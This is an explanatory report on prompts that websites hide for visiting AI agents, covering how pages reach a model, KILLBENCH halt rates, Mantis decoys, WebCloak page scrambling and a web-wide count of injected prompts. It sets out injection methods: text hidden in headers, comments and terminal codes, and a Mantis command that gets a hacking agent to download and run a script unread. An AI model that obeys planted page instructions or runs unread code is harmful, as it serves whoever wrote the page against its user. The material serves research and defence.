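# Testing website defences against AI agents, from benchmarks to live traffic

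## How a website can address an AI agent that visits it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task on the web by reading pages, clicking, typing and sending requests. The agent operator is the person or organisation that sets the task and controls the agent's instructions. Many tasks are ordinary, like finding a flight or filling in a form, but an agent can also harvest personal details, post abuse or search a site for security holes. The site operator controls the website's content and server but doesn't choose the agent or its task.

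Site operators have long used robots.txt, a public file that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone, but nothing enforces it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found language-model bots widely ignoring the file, and reports that only 2% of the ten thousand most popular sites actively block such bots. Some site operators have therefore tried writing text into their own pages in the hope that a visiting agent's model will treat it as an instruction. This text, called a defensive prompt, is meant to stop, mislead or expose the agent.

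Most of the evidence that defensive prompts work comes from simulated sites, which are copies or imitations of websites in a closed environment. Researchers choose the agent, the task and when the model receives the prompt. A live test runs on a public site or server, with visitors the researchers do not control. How well results from simulated sites apply to live ones depends a good deal on how a page gets from a server into a model.

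### From the server to the model

An agent consists of a language model, which picks the next action, and the code around it, called the harness, which does the rest. Suppose an agent operator wants a list of a university department's staff. The harness puts that request, along with its own standing instructions, into the model's input. The model responds with an action, such as opening the department's web address, and the harness carries it out, often in a real browser.

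The server's response consists of headers, which are short lines of technical information that a browser does not display, and a body, which is usually HTML, the markup from which the browser builds the page. The browser turns the HTML into a tree of elements that scripts can alter, called the document object model (DOM). It also derives a sparser tree, called the accessibility tree, for screen readers and other assistive software. Then it draws the page that a person sees. The harness converts one or more of these versions into a form the model accepts and adds the result to the model's input. The model then picks another action, and the loop repeats.

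| What the harness passes on | What the model receives | Which of the site operator's words can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Stripped text | The words of the page without markup | Visible text and often hidden text, with no sign that the page hides it |
| HTML | Words, tags, attributes, scripts, comments | Hidden text and comments too, with markup that may give the hiding away |
| Raw response | HTML plus headers | Everything the server sends |
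| Accessibility tree | Headings, links, buttons and fields with their labels | Roughly what a screen reader would announce; some hidden elements drop out |
| Screenshot | A picture of the current window | Only what the browser has painted there |

The versions of a page differ greatly in length. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on old versions of websites, shows an early Wikipedia home page in three forms. A link that needs a line or two of tags in HTML becomes a number, the word "link" and a label in the accessibility tree. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field takes up more than a hundred lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. The version an agent receives also determines how it acts. Iqbal (2026) explains in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that a harness that passes on text attaches an identifier to each element, and the model clicks an element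 by giving its identifier. With a screenshot, the model has to give a position on the screen.

Real products fall on different rows of the table. Kang and colleagues classify the computer-use agents from Anthropic and Google as vision-based because they work from screenshots. Browser Use, an open-source framework, parses HTML, while the web-surfing component of Microsoft's AutoGen relies on the accessibility tree. An agent that works from the DOM may receive a sentence at the foot of the page immediately, whereas one that works from screenshots has to scroll down to see it and may finish its task first.

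No single format for presenting web pages to models will become standard soon, because the best choice depends on the model. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that the more capable proprietary models in its tests did better with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while less capable open-source models often did worse with HTML. An agent operator who changes models therefore has a reason to change the page format too. A site operator who hides a defensive prompt in a header or an HTML comment is unknowingly relying on the visiting agent's harness to pass that text to the model.

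### Why page text can work as an instruction

Whatever form the harness picks for the page, it puts the page in the same input as the agent operator's request. This shared input makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text in material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) attributes the weakness to the lack of any reliable mechanism for separating the developer's instructions from third-party content once both are in the same natural-language text.

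Older software can keep data separate from instructions. In SQL, the language of databases, a programmer can mark a visitor's entry as data, and the database engine will never run it as a command, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that language models offer nothing comparable. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no inherent distinction between data and instructions. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it for interview. The model may follow that instruction, although the recruiter supplied the CV only as something to assess.

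Developers have tried to add the missing separation between instructions and content afterwards. They train models to give the operator's instructions priority over any apparent instructions in the content, mark the content as content, and scan it for suspicious phrases. David C judges that these measures lower the risk but may never remove it, so page text will probably continue to influence models to some extent. But no site operator can count on that influence in a given case, and developers are working to reduce it. When Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on a summarising task, even the most susceptible group followed the page's instruction in only 8% of runs on the page format where it complied most often.

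### The usual attack, turned round

Nearly all writing on prompt injection treats it as an attack on the agent's user. In April 2026, Google's security team reported on a search of the public web for prompt injections. It described the danger as an AI system processing a web page, email or document that contains malicious instructions, and following them instead of doing what the user wanted. Iqbal's security model for browsing agents assumes that the user, browser, harness and site are trustworthy, and that the attacker is a third party, such as an advertiser whose material appears on the page. The model excludes attackers who control the site itself.

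A defensive prompt belongs to that excluded case. The site operator writes the injected text, and the adversary is the agent operator, who may be using the agent to do harm. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, ask whether the channel that lets an attacker redirect an honest user's agent can also let a site halt a dishonest user's agent. They call this the "symmetric inverse" of the familiar question. According to *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), two research groups independently arrived at the idea of defensive prompts in late 2024. Both planted instructions in honeypots, which are decoy systems without legitimate users that attract and record attackers. One group's instructions were meant to make the attacking agent reveal itself, and the other's were meant to make it sabotage its own attack.

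Techniques that protect an honest user from injected text also protect a dishonest one, because the harness cannot distinguish a site's justified warning from a fraudster's trick. Iqbal's system, for example, presents the page to the model one element at a time, so the wording of one element never affects the decision about another. If an agent operator used that design to harvest staff records, a notice in the page's first paragraph would not affect the model's decision about the "next page" link. Lee and colleagues accept this point and write that a halting prompt must work despite whatever defences the agent has.

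### What a defensive prompt is for

Site operators use defensive prompts with three aims, and testers need to know which one they are testing, because each has a different measure of success.

A website can use a prompt to try to halt the agent. For example, a rowing club's members' page might carry a note telling automated visitors that the club has not agreed to anyone copying the addresses, and asking them to stop and tell whoever sent them that the job cannot be done. The prompt succeeds if the agent ends its run before it has copied anything. Lee and colleagues built their benchmark, KILLBENCH, around halting agents in this way. It gives each agent 550 harmful tasks on simulated websites and measures the halt rate, the share of runs that stop on meeting the prompt.

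A website can try to degrade the agent's work, letting it run but making its output worthless or its run expensive. A bookshop, for example, could add a hidden remark sending automated readers to a "complete catalogue" of books that do not exist. The scraper would work for hours and return useless data. Google's team found a similar real case on the public web, an instruction that lures AI readers to a page that streams text without end. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which covers agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, describes a similar defence. Misleading files and prompts cause the attacking agent to follow false leads, use up its budget and report wrong findings. It is debatable whether this counts as defence. Khodayari and colleagues classify prompts that corrupt a model's output as offensive, and keep the word "defensive" for prompts that protect data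 or identify bots.

The prompt can also aim to make the agent reveal itself. For example, a village newsletter could place a request beside its contact form, in lettering too faint for people to notice, that any automated writer mention a kingfisher. A message about parking that mentions a kingfisher probably came from an agent. This aim requires the least change in the model's behaviour, because the agent can continue its task, but it also achieves the least by itself, since somebody still has to block the sender or discard the message. Pasquini and colleagues have since developed traps that need no injected instruction. In one, a decoy service releases fake credentials only after the visitor describes in writing the change it intends to make, and the style of the description helps to identify the model.

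### The chain that a test has to measure

A defensive prompt prevents harm only if four things happen in order: the agent visits a page that carries the prompt, the prompt reaches the model's input (delivery), the model does what the prompt says (compliance), and compliance prevents the harm. Lee and colleagues separate delivery from compliance with particular care. Delivery fails if the harness loses the text when converting the page, or cuts a long page short before the text appears. Compliance fails if the model reads the text but does not follow it.

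The end-to-end effect is the product of the four steps, where each probability counts only the cases that survived the step before:

effect = P(visit) × P(delivery, given a visit) × P(compliance, given delivery) × P(harm prevented, given compliance)

In an invented example of 100 harmful runs, the agent opens a page containing the prompt in 80, and the prompt reaches the model in 40 of those. The model stops in 24 of the 40. In 6 of those 24, the operator starts again with another model and gets what they wanted, so the prompt prevents harm in 18 of the 100 runs. A laboratory test in which the model always sees the prompt would give a stopping rate of 24 out of 40, or 60%.

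In KILLBENCH, Lee and colleagues put the prompt into the second page of every run and used a single harness throughout, so every agent that had not already refused its task received the text. They say their halt rates, which ranged from almost nothing to 98% depending on the prompt and the agent, are therefore an upper bound on the end-to-end effect. They did not measure whether agents that kept going achieved the harm, and they count any run that continues to the end as not halted. Their reason is that the injected text may make a model use its tools worse even if it ignores the order to stop, so nobody could tell whether the harm failed because the agent obeyed or because it was confused. The bound therefore covers only harm that the prompt prevents through compliance. The prompt may also prevent some harm by confusing the agent, which is a success for a site operator who wants to degrade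 agents.

The bound also depends on the live agents resembling the tested ones, and multiplying figures from separate tests can be misleading. Suppose half of all agents read HTML and comply with a hidden prompt 10% of the time. The other half work from screenshots and would comply 90% of the time if they saw the prompt, but the hidden text never appears in a screenshot. A delivery test would give 50%, and so would a compliance test that shows the text to every agent. The product is 25%, but the true figure is 5%, because the agents most likely to comply never receive the prompt. Only a test that follows the same agents through all the steps can detect this error.

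### What a simulated site leaves out

Some of the gap comes from differences between copied and live pages. Iqbal cites measurements that found third-party material on 92% of pages, and a median of 66 third parties per site among the top thousand. A self-hosted copy has no live advertisements or embedded services, so a defensive prompt on it competes with less other content. The accessibility tree is also tidier on copies. *Region4Web* (2026), which evaluates agents on WebArena's simulated sites, acknowledges that the tree's quality is consistent there but varies across real sites, where some pages draw their content as graphics and provide few labels.

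The larger differences concern the visitors.

- The agents are unknown. In KILLBENCH the researchers pick the model and the harness. A site operator sees only requests arriving at a server, a position that Pasquini and colleagues call blind and passive. Running the test on a public address does not cure this by itself: Kang and colleagues recorded visits to a real domain and told six agent types apart without error, but they had launched those agents themselves.
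- The tasks are unknown. The same sequence of page views could come from a journalist's research assistant or from someone assembling a list of targets for fraud.
- There is no ground truth, meaning no independent record of what each visitor was and why it left. Lee and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning and count how many halted runs named the prompt as the cause. In a live server's log, requests cease, and the agent may have obeyed, crashed, run out of money or finished the job.
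- The visitors are mixed. People, search-engine crawlers and benign agents, which do lawful tasks that the site has no good reason to stop, arrive alongside the harmful ones. The base rate, the share of visits that come from harmful agents, may be tiny, and then even a rare false positive (a benign agent or a person whom the defence stops or flags by mistake) can outnumber the catches.
- Agent operators react. One of KILLBENCH's agents carries standing orders to ignore halting text in pages, which is a fair start, but it is one countermeasure fixed in advance. An adaptive operator, who knows or suspects that a defence exists, can try again after each failure with a different model, a different page format or a filter for hidden text.
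- Models change. A halt rate belongs to a named version on a certain date. Pasquini and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist injected instructions, and Lee and colleagues expect that a site would need a library of prompts, with new versions as the models change.

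## Mantis and WebCloak: decoy services and scrambled pages

Mantis and WebCloak are defences that try to degrade an agent's work instead of halting it. Their tests come closer to measuring the harm itself than KILLBENCH, whose halt rates count only the runs that stopped. Each has one narrow task whose outcome a program can check. The Mantis test records whether an agent obtains a secret string from a machine, and the WebCloak test counts how many of a page's image addresses a scraper recovers. The researchers launched every agent themselves in both tests.

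### How Mantis traps a hacking agent

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a defence for a machine whose owner does not know which of its services has a security hole. The attacker is an AI agent that starts with only the machine's network address. Such an agent usually scans the machine for running services and then attacks the one its model judges weakest, and Mantis exploits this habit.

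1. It runs a decoy service with an obvious flaw next to the real services. One decoy is a file server that lets anyone log in as "anonymous". Another is a web login page that accepts SQL injection, a database command typed into a form field, and displays a database error that hints at the flaw. Hacking exercises are full of such services, so models are likely to try them first. Mantis can also hide a remark in the decoy's technical headers that names the flaw.
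2. It waits until the agent has broken into the decoy. Someone who exploits a security hole probably means harm, so the break-in is evidence of intent. Pasquini and colleagues also found a model easier to steer once it had made some progress with its attack.
3. It adds injected text to the decoy's next response. The text congratulates the agent on having almost compromised the machine and gives one more command that will finish the job. This worked better than the familiar order to ignore all previous instructions. Terminal control codes and HTML comments keep the text off a person's screen, but the agent's model receives the raw characters.

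The command in the third step has one of two purposes. The first is to trap the agent in a tarpit, a second file server with an endless tree of fake folders. Mantis creates new subfolders whenever the agent opens one, gives them names like "credentials_dump", and repeats with every listing that the critical data must be there. It can also return thousands of folders at a time, which fills the model's input and raises the bill for an agent operator who pays by the token.

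The other objective is to attack the agent's operator. The command makes the agent open a connection from its own machine that lets the defender control the machine. Models often rejected the plain command as malicious, so the injected text tells the agent to download a script and run it without reading it. Breaking into someone else's computer carries legal risk, and it does little harm to an operator who runs the agent in a well-isolated environment.

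### Ten runs per setup on three easy machines

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis on three machines from HackTheBox, a training platform for security testers. All three were rated "very easy", and each had one real service that lets visitors in without a proper login. Easy targets make the test harder for Mantis, because the agent can succeed quickly if it ignores the decoy. They also make it clearer whether Mantis caused a failure. On two harder machines, the best agent failed all five undefended attempts, so its failure with Mantis running would prove little.

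Three open-source hacking agents attacked these machines, mostly using GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each combination of agent, model, machine, decoy and objective ran 10 times, for a total of about 450 defended runs in the main comparison. Each run lasted at most 30 rounds. The agent won if it obtained the secret string. Mantis won only if it achieved its objective and the agent failed to obtain the string, so a run could end without a winner.

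Without Mantis, the agents obtained the string in 9 or 10 runs out of 10 in most combinations, and in 6 out of 10 in the least successful one. With Mantis they succeeded in fewer than 3% of runs, and Mantis achieved its objective in about 95%. Most of the exceptions occurred because the agent never received the injected text. With the web decoy, agents sometimes made mistakes in their SQL injection, gave up and moved on to the real service. The decoy file server, which required only an anonymous login, did better.

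The 95% success rate comes from 2024 models, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist injected instructions. Pasquini and colleagues write that agents explore the tarpit indefinitely, but they counted a run as a success if the agent was still inside after 30 rounds, and their cost figures cover only the first 10 rounds in the tarpit. An operator with a spending limit would lose at most that amount. The cost also depended on the harness, and HackingBuddyGPT, one of the three agents, stayed cheap because it truncates long inputs.

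The tests used no outside traffic. The attacking agents ran in virtual machines without general internet access, whereas Palisade Research put its honeypot from the same period on public servers. The tests also left out ordinary visitors, though a defence that responds only to a break-in should rarely affect them.

### Later decoys rely less on injected commands

Mantis works only if the model obeys a written instruction. Later systems instead plant decoys for the agent to find as it pursues its own goal. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) had already added tricks that exploit agents' biases and limited memory. AgentSnare and AgentTrap followed in 2026. AgentSnare adds fake files and services during the attack, choosing them based on what the agent has done so far, and leads the agent to a decoy computer simulated by a language model. AgentTrap places false addresses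 beside the vulnerable one and gives the agent fake responses that build on each other.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of AgentSnare and AgentTrap. AgentSnare was tested on 15 tasks from CVE-Bench, a collection of web applications with publicly documented security holes, and no agent broke into the real target even with three attempts per task. AgentTrap lowered the attackers' success rate on web tasks from 95.8% to 79.2%. Both results come from set tasks, not from traffic on the public internet. In both systems the real security hole stays reachable, so the protection lasts only while the agent prefers the bait.

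Roh and colleagues try to remove that dependence by moving the attacker elsewhere. Before any attack, two agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 study the application's source code. One lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely, and the other plans lures, such as fake pages and fake passwords. During the attack, a router that runs ordinary code without a language model watches the requests. If a visitor touches a lure or sends an attack to one of the predicted places, the router treats them as a confirmed attacker and from then on sends all their requests to a shadow, an isolated copy of the application that contains a fake secret.

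| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, lures and shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is a more realistic opponent than the agents in the Mantis tests, because criminals and spies were using this open-source attack framework in real intrusions within weeks of its release in July 2026. The instructions to both attackers told them to distrust convenient shortcuts, with or without the defence. In the defended runs, ARTEX's attacks still worked on 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20, but they hit the shadow. The router had usually confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after about six requests. In 30 of its 110 valid defended runs, which include runs against a second version of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret to its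 operator as genuine. This also helps the site operator, since the attacker may leave believing that it has succeeded.

These runs also took place on isolated networks without outside traffic. Each attacker had its own entrance to the application, so the router never had to work out which requests belonged together. Roh and colleagues call this separation their most exposed assumption. On a public site, an attacker who changed address would start again as a new visitor. They ran each task only once per condition and did not compare the shadow with simply blocking the same visitors. Their stand-in for honest traffic was a crawler that followed links. The router never confirmed it as an attacker in 117 runs, though it twice marked it as suspicious when broken links on one site produced a burst of errors. The crawler did not log in, search or upload anything, and a person whom the router wrongly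 confirmed as an attacker would stay on the fake copy.

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, Google and elsewhere, is a framework for testing decoys, not a defence. A language model imitates 16 web back ends, the server programs behind websites, and AI agents attack these imitations with a fixed goal, such as deleting a database table or changing an administrator's password. Two control tasks help interpret the results. In one, the same agents attack real versions of the 16 programs, some vulnerable and some secure, which tests whether they can hack at all and whether they mistake real programs for decoys. In the other, the decoy has to pass the functional tests of the program it imitates.

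The decoys that ran on language models received 78.5 requests per attack on average, against 30.7 for simple rule-based ones, and in most setups the agents identified well under 40% of them as decoys. This test also deliberately excluded outside traffic. Vero and colleagues argue that a honeypot on the public internet gives a sparse signal that nobody can control, and that its builders may have to wait a long time to learn anything from it. Testing without outside traffic suits a developer who wants to compare two decoys quickly, but it cannot show how many real attackers would find either one. It also cannot measure harm, because there is no real system behind the decoy.

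*WebMaze* (Zeng, Luo and Li, 2026) puts the decoys inside a working website. Traps tied to the site's own functions lead a scanning agent from real pages into a generated set of false ones. In tests on 12 web applications with three scanners that had not been told of the defence, decoys made up an average of 93.0% of the distinct pages a scanner requested per run. This figure measures only diversion, because the remaining 7% could still include the page with the security hole.

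### How WebCloak scrambles a page

WebCloak protects a site's content from agents that copy it, a much more common worry than hacking. Li, Qiu and colleagues describe it in *WebCloak*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It exploits a weakness in how scraping agents work. The pages the researchers collected average 332,000 tokens of HTML, more than many models accept, so an agent's harness has to shorten a page before the model interprets it. WebCloak interferes with both the shortening and the interpretation.

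WebCloak's first layer, structural obfuscation, targets the harness. Ordinary HTML marks a picture with an image tag that contains the picture's address. WebCloak can replace the tag with a generic element, encrypt the address and store it under a random name. It may leave a false address in its place. The names change with every session, so a scraping rule that works on one visit fails on the next. A script in the page reverses the process in the visitor's browser, so a person sees the usual pictures.

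In its second layer, semantic misdirection, WebCloak writes defensive prompts into hidden elements before and after each picture, and into the picture's alternative text, the description that screen readers read aloud. Some prompts describe the picture as only a placeholder. Others cite a site policy against extraction, which is meant to trigger the model's safety training, or give a false address as the true one. One language model drafts the prompts and a second acts as the scraper, and WebCloak keeps and refines the versions that defeat the scraper most often. This takes about three minutes per page, compared with 13 milliseconds for the first layer.

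### The 237 pages and the fall to zero

The 237 test cases are saved copies of real pages from 50 popular sites, including Amazon, Airbnb, Pinterest and IMDb. Li and colleagues downloaded each page with its files, made it work offline and compared it with a screenshot of the live original. Annotators then marked 10,895 pictures that a scraper would target. The default task was to extract every image address, and the main measure was recall, the share of the marked pictures whose addresses the scraper found.

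Three scrapers took the full test. One asks Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a scraping program, Crawl4AI has a language model built into its crawler, and Browser Use operates a browser. On unprotected pages their recall was between 54% and 63%, although another table in the same paper puts it at 60% to 71%. With WebCloak it was 0% for all three. The paper's headline drop, from 88.7% to 0%, comes from 27 pages that Li and colleagues picked because scrapers did especially well on them. On those pages they also compared WebCloak with simpler defences:

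| Recall on the 27 pages | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Crawl4AI | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 93.1% | 95.3% | 77.7% |
| Scrambling the whole source code | 0% | 95.3% | 74.6% |
| Loading pictures later by script | 0% | 89.8% | 74.3% |
| Renaming image tags, always the same way | 9.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain warnings to AI scrapers | 81.8% | 80.5% | 57.8% |
| WebCloak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The row of plain warnings is closest to what a site operator might write by hand, and those warnings had far less effect than wording optimised by a model. Li and colleagues also tested the second layer alone, deleting its prompts step by step. With 90% of the prompts gone, recall was only 30.5% for Crawl4AI and 21.2% for Browser Use. With all of them gone, it rose to 85% or more. Defensive prompts can therefore disrupt scraping without scrambled markup, at least on these pages and with these models.

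Renaming the image tags did almost as well as WebCloak, and the conference's reviewers noted that it offers limited advantage over standard defences. Li and colleagues reply that the difference appears once the agent operator adapts. When they asked Gemini to study the page again after a failure, its recall rose from 0% to 52.3% against the fixed renaming, but reached only 0.13% against WebCloak's changing names. Even when they gave scrapers an example of the scrambled markup and told them to ignore the warnings, the best result against the full defence was 1.58%.

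In a study with 35 participants, about nine in ten disagreed that the protected pages looked different or worked worse. The participants compared pages by eye, so the study does not cover people who rely on screen readers. The protected pages also loaded more slowly, but the paper gives conflicting figures for the delay in Chrome on a Mac. In the text, the largest item on the page appeared 0.88 seconds later, while the table lists 4.52 seconds for that measure and 0.88 seconds for the first item to appear.

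Other researchers have also worked on defences in the page itself. Brach and colleagues proposed techniques against scrapers that use language models in *Ghosts in the Markup* (2025), which is cited by *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (2026), a benchmark of such scrapers. *Out of Sight* (2026) targets a later stage, when an agent compresses what it has read. Its method, CAPE, changes the content so that the compressed version loses information. The paper reports a 59.7% drop in accuracy in workflows built with LangGraph and GitHub Copilot.

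### What a saved page keeps and loses

A saved copy of a page keeps the real markup, which matters when testing a defence that changes markup. Researchers who build a test site from scratch tend to write short, orderly pages, and a harness may handle those quite differently from a shop page with hundreds of thousands of tokens. A saved copy also stays the same between runs. Live pages change by the hour and differ between visitors, so two scrapers might face different images, and researchers couldn't tell what share of the images each had found.

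However, Li and colleagues disabled the pages' scripts for advertising, visitor statistics and faulty delayed loading, and replaced sets of alternative picture sizes with a single address. The reviewers were also concerned that the collection has no social media sites, which scrapers value highly.

The copies do not include the sites' servers. Li and colleagues write that the copies retain the sites' existing measures against scraping, but this can be true only of measures inside the page. A live site may also limit how fast a visitor requests pages, block suspicious addresses or demand a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs). These measures might have kept some of the three scrapers from reaching the live pages, and WebCloak would then have had less to prevent than the 88.7% indicates.

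The tests also leave out repeat visits, although WebCloak changes its random names in every session because scrapers return. They give a scraper a page and at most a few further attempts, whereas a real scraper could collect the same product page fifty times and compare the versions. Site operators also change their pages, and the three minutes WebCloak needs to write new prompts would be a burden on a busy site. Li and colleagues report that the protection held in a small simulation where the pictures changed but the old prompts stayed.

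The biggest gap in the tests is how agent operators might react to the defence. The adaptive operators in the WebCloak tests only give the scraper better instructions. Li and colleagues leave out people who would repair code by hand for each page or rebuild an agent's harness, because they want to stop easy scraping by people with modest skills. But an operator may not need to unscramble the markup. The browser has to request each picture from the server under its real address, so a harness that records network traffic could collect the addresses. A harness that takes screenshots could copy the pictures themselves, and the test would still record a recall of 0%, since it counts only addresses. Once one person had built and shared such a tool, others could use it without any skill.

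## Hidden instructions already on the public web

KILLBENCH, Mantis and WebCloak came from researchers, but some site operators already write instructions to AI agents into their own pages. To count them, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive that stores copies of billions of web pages each month. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is one named server address, usually a single site). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and validated the matches by hand. Manual validation matters because most of the raw matches in a similar search by Google came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

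Khodayari and colleagues added examples from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. The full collection has 15,387 confirmed prompts on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. About 78% of the prompts are in the site's own content, and most of the rest are in content hosted by a third-party platform. Only 1.4% came from users' interactions with a page, so site operators probably wrote, or at least installed, most of the prompts.

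### Eight pages in a million

Only the Common Crawl pages can give a rate, because Censys and Shodan served as targeted sources of extra examples. Khodayari and colleagues found prompts on 9,676 of those pages:

9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000008

That is about one page in 124,000. The rate by host is higher, but it would be only about one in 12,000 even if all 2,042 hosts had come from Common Crawl.

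The true rate must be higher, because a phrase search misses instructions in unusual wording, in images and often in languages other than English. It also misses text that appears only when the page runs. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that stores some of its instructions in encoded form and decodes them in the visitor's browser after a delay. A site operator can also send the instructions only to visitors that look like AI agents, and send Common Crawl an ordinary page.

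Google notes that Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling. The archive therefore probably underrepresents defensive prompts more than other kinds, since site operators who object to scraping enough to write one have often disallowed crawling too.

The rate per page is also a poor measure of how often an agent encounters a prompt. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains than further down the ranking, with prompts concentrated between ranks 100,000 and one million. Job listings and shops were among the exceptions, with higher rates even on some popular sites. An agent searching for jobs will probably encounter more of these prompts than one reading the news.

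### What the prompts are for

Two researchers sorted the prompts by purpose. A prompt could receive several labels.

| Purpose | Prompts | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting the model's output with nonsense or endless text | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
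| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Data protection, the larger of the study's two defensive groups, divides almost evenly between prompts about personal information, which are spread over 1,501 hosts, and prompts about copyright, which are concentrated on 357. Some are plain refusals, while others make odd requests. One instructs the model to print a warning about ethical AI use and then return all its results as ASCII art. In another, a musician asks AI systems not to train on a song but to stream it several billion times.

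Most of the bot-identification prompts (2,499) instruct an AI to include a certain word or phrase in what it writes, such as a form entry or forum post. The other 598 are honeypots, found on only 18 hosts. One of these instructs the agent to request a particular page and attach its model's name and the sum of two numbers. A simple crawler that follows links would not do the sum, so a request with the right answer suggests that a language model sent it.

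The labels overlap, so adding the two defensive groups together would count some prompts twice. Defensive prompts make up 27% of the collection if every bot-identification prompt also carries the data-protection label, and 47% if none does. The larger uncertainty is how to classify the nonsense prompts, which Khodayari and colleagues file as offensive. Nonsense and data-protection prompts appear on 1,840 and 1,795 of the 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,593 hosts must carry both. One prompt in the data-protection group combines the two, telling the model to return random numbers and then declaring that anyone who trains on the site gives up their intellectual property. If spoiling a scraper's work counts as defence, defensive prompts probably make up most of what the study found.

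### Half the prompts sit where most agents never look

About 70% of the prompts are in places that a browser never displays. The largest group, 7,887 prompts (51% of the collection), is in HTTP headers, mostly under invented names such as "X-AI" and "X-LLM". Another 1,996 are in structured data, the machine-readable summaries that sites provide for search engines, and 675 are in comments. Most of the prompts in ordinary page elements are also hidden, by tiny type, matching colours or an overlapping element. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages in a real browser in January 2026, only 236 prompts were visible.

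Headers reach a model only in the raw response, so agents that work from the DOM, the accessibility tree or screenshots never receive the half of the collection's prompts that are in headers. An agent that works from screenshots could have received about 1.5% of the whole collection. Site operators who put prompts in headers reach some scrapers, which is perhaps all they want, but miss most agents that operate a browser.

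Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested on a small scale whether hidden instructions reach the model. He published an imitation council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. A text extractor dropped two of them, one in an HTML comment and one in an image's alternative text, and passed on the other four as ordinary sentences. Human visitors saw a price of £52. The model received the same price and, a little further on, an instruction to tell the user that the service was free.

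### The same few prompts, often a year old

Most of the 15,387 prompts are copies. Khodayari and colleagues ignored small variations, such as the animal a prompt mentions, and found 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the collection. The most common template appears 3,504 times. The "X-LLM" header appears on 1,017 hosts, nearly always once per host, which suggests a shared configuration or a single product, though the researchers don't trace its origin.

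An agent operator could easily filter out nearly all the prompts in the collection by removing text that matches the 54 templates. Developers can also train their models to resist the prompts, because Khodayari and colleagues published the text without the sites' names and sent it to the companies whose models they had tested.

Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive to find out how old the prompts were. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already had a prompt. The share was 77% at six months and 66% at twelve. They take this as a sign that the prompts are durable, but they checked only pages that still had a prompt in October 2025, so the figures leave out prompts that site operators had already deleted.

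The browser check in January 2026 tested whether prompts found earlier were still present, and its results are less clear. Of the 4,608 prompts in page elements, 34% were no longer found. Some had disappeared because a listing expired or a form changed, and some sites may have shown the automated browser a different page. Prompts in headers may last longer because they are part of a server's settings, not the text of a single page.

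### 81 successes in 5,200 summaries

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey these prompts. They removed duplicates, drew 100 prompts at random and picked one page for each. They then asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and read each answer themselves. In 81 runs, about 1.6%, the model followed the injected instruction instead of summarising the page.

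| Format the model received | Followed the prompt | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the markup stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed the prompt most often in plain text, probably because, as with Saxton's page, plain text carries no sign that a sentence was hidden. Small models (up to 8 billion parameters) were the most susceptible, following the prompt in 8.0% of plain-text runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The medium-sized and closed-source models hardly ever complied in the other three formats. The closed-source group had only two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini.

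A run that crashes looks the same as resistance in a compliance rate. HTML and raw responses are long, and many pages exceeded the model's input limit, so the run failed before the model could follow any instruction. These failures don't fully explain the lower compliance with HTML, although Khodayari and colleagues suggest that richer formats often reduce compliance only because of them. If every failed HTML run had gone through and the models had complied at 8%, the highest rate in the study, the HTML rate would have risen from 1.1% to 2.7%, still below the 3.9% for plain text. Length probably explains part of the gap, and the visible markup explains more.

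The 3.9% plain-text figure may understate how often models obey the prompts they receive. Converting a page to plain text removes its headers and normally its comments and metadata, where many of the prompts sit. The researchers recorded whether the model obeyed and whether it noticed the injection, but did not separately record whether the prompt survived the conversion. Some of the plain-text runs therefore probably tested a model that had received no prompt, and the rate among models that did receive one could be much higher.

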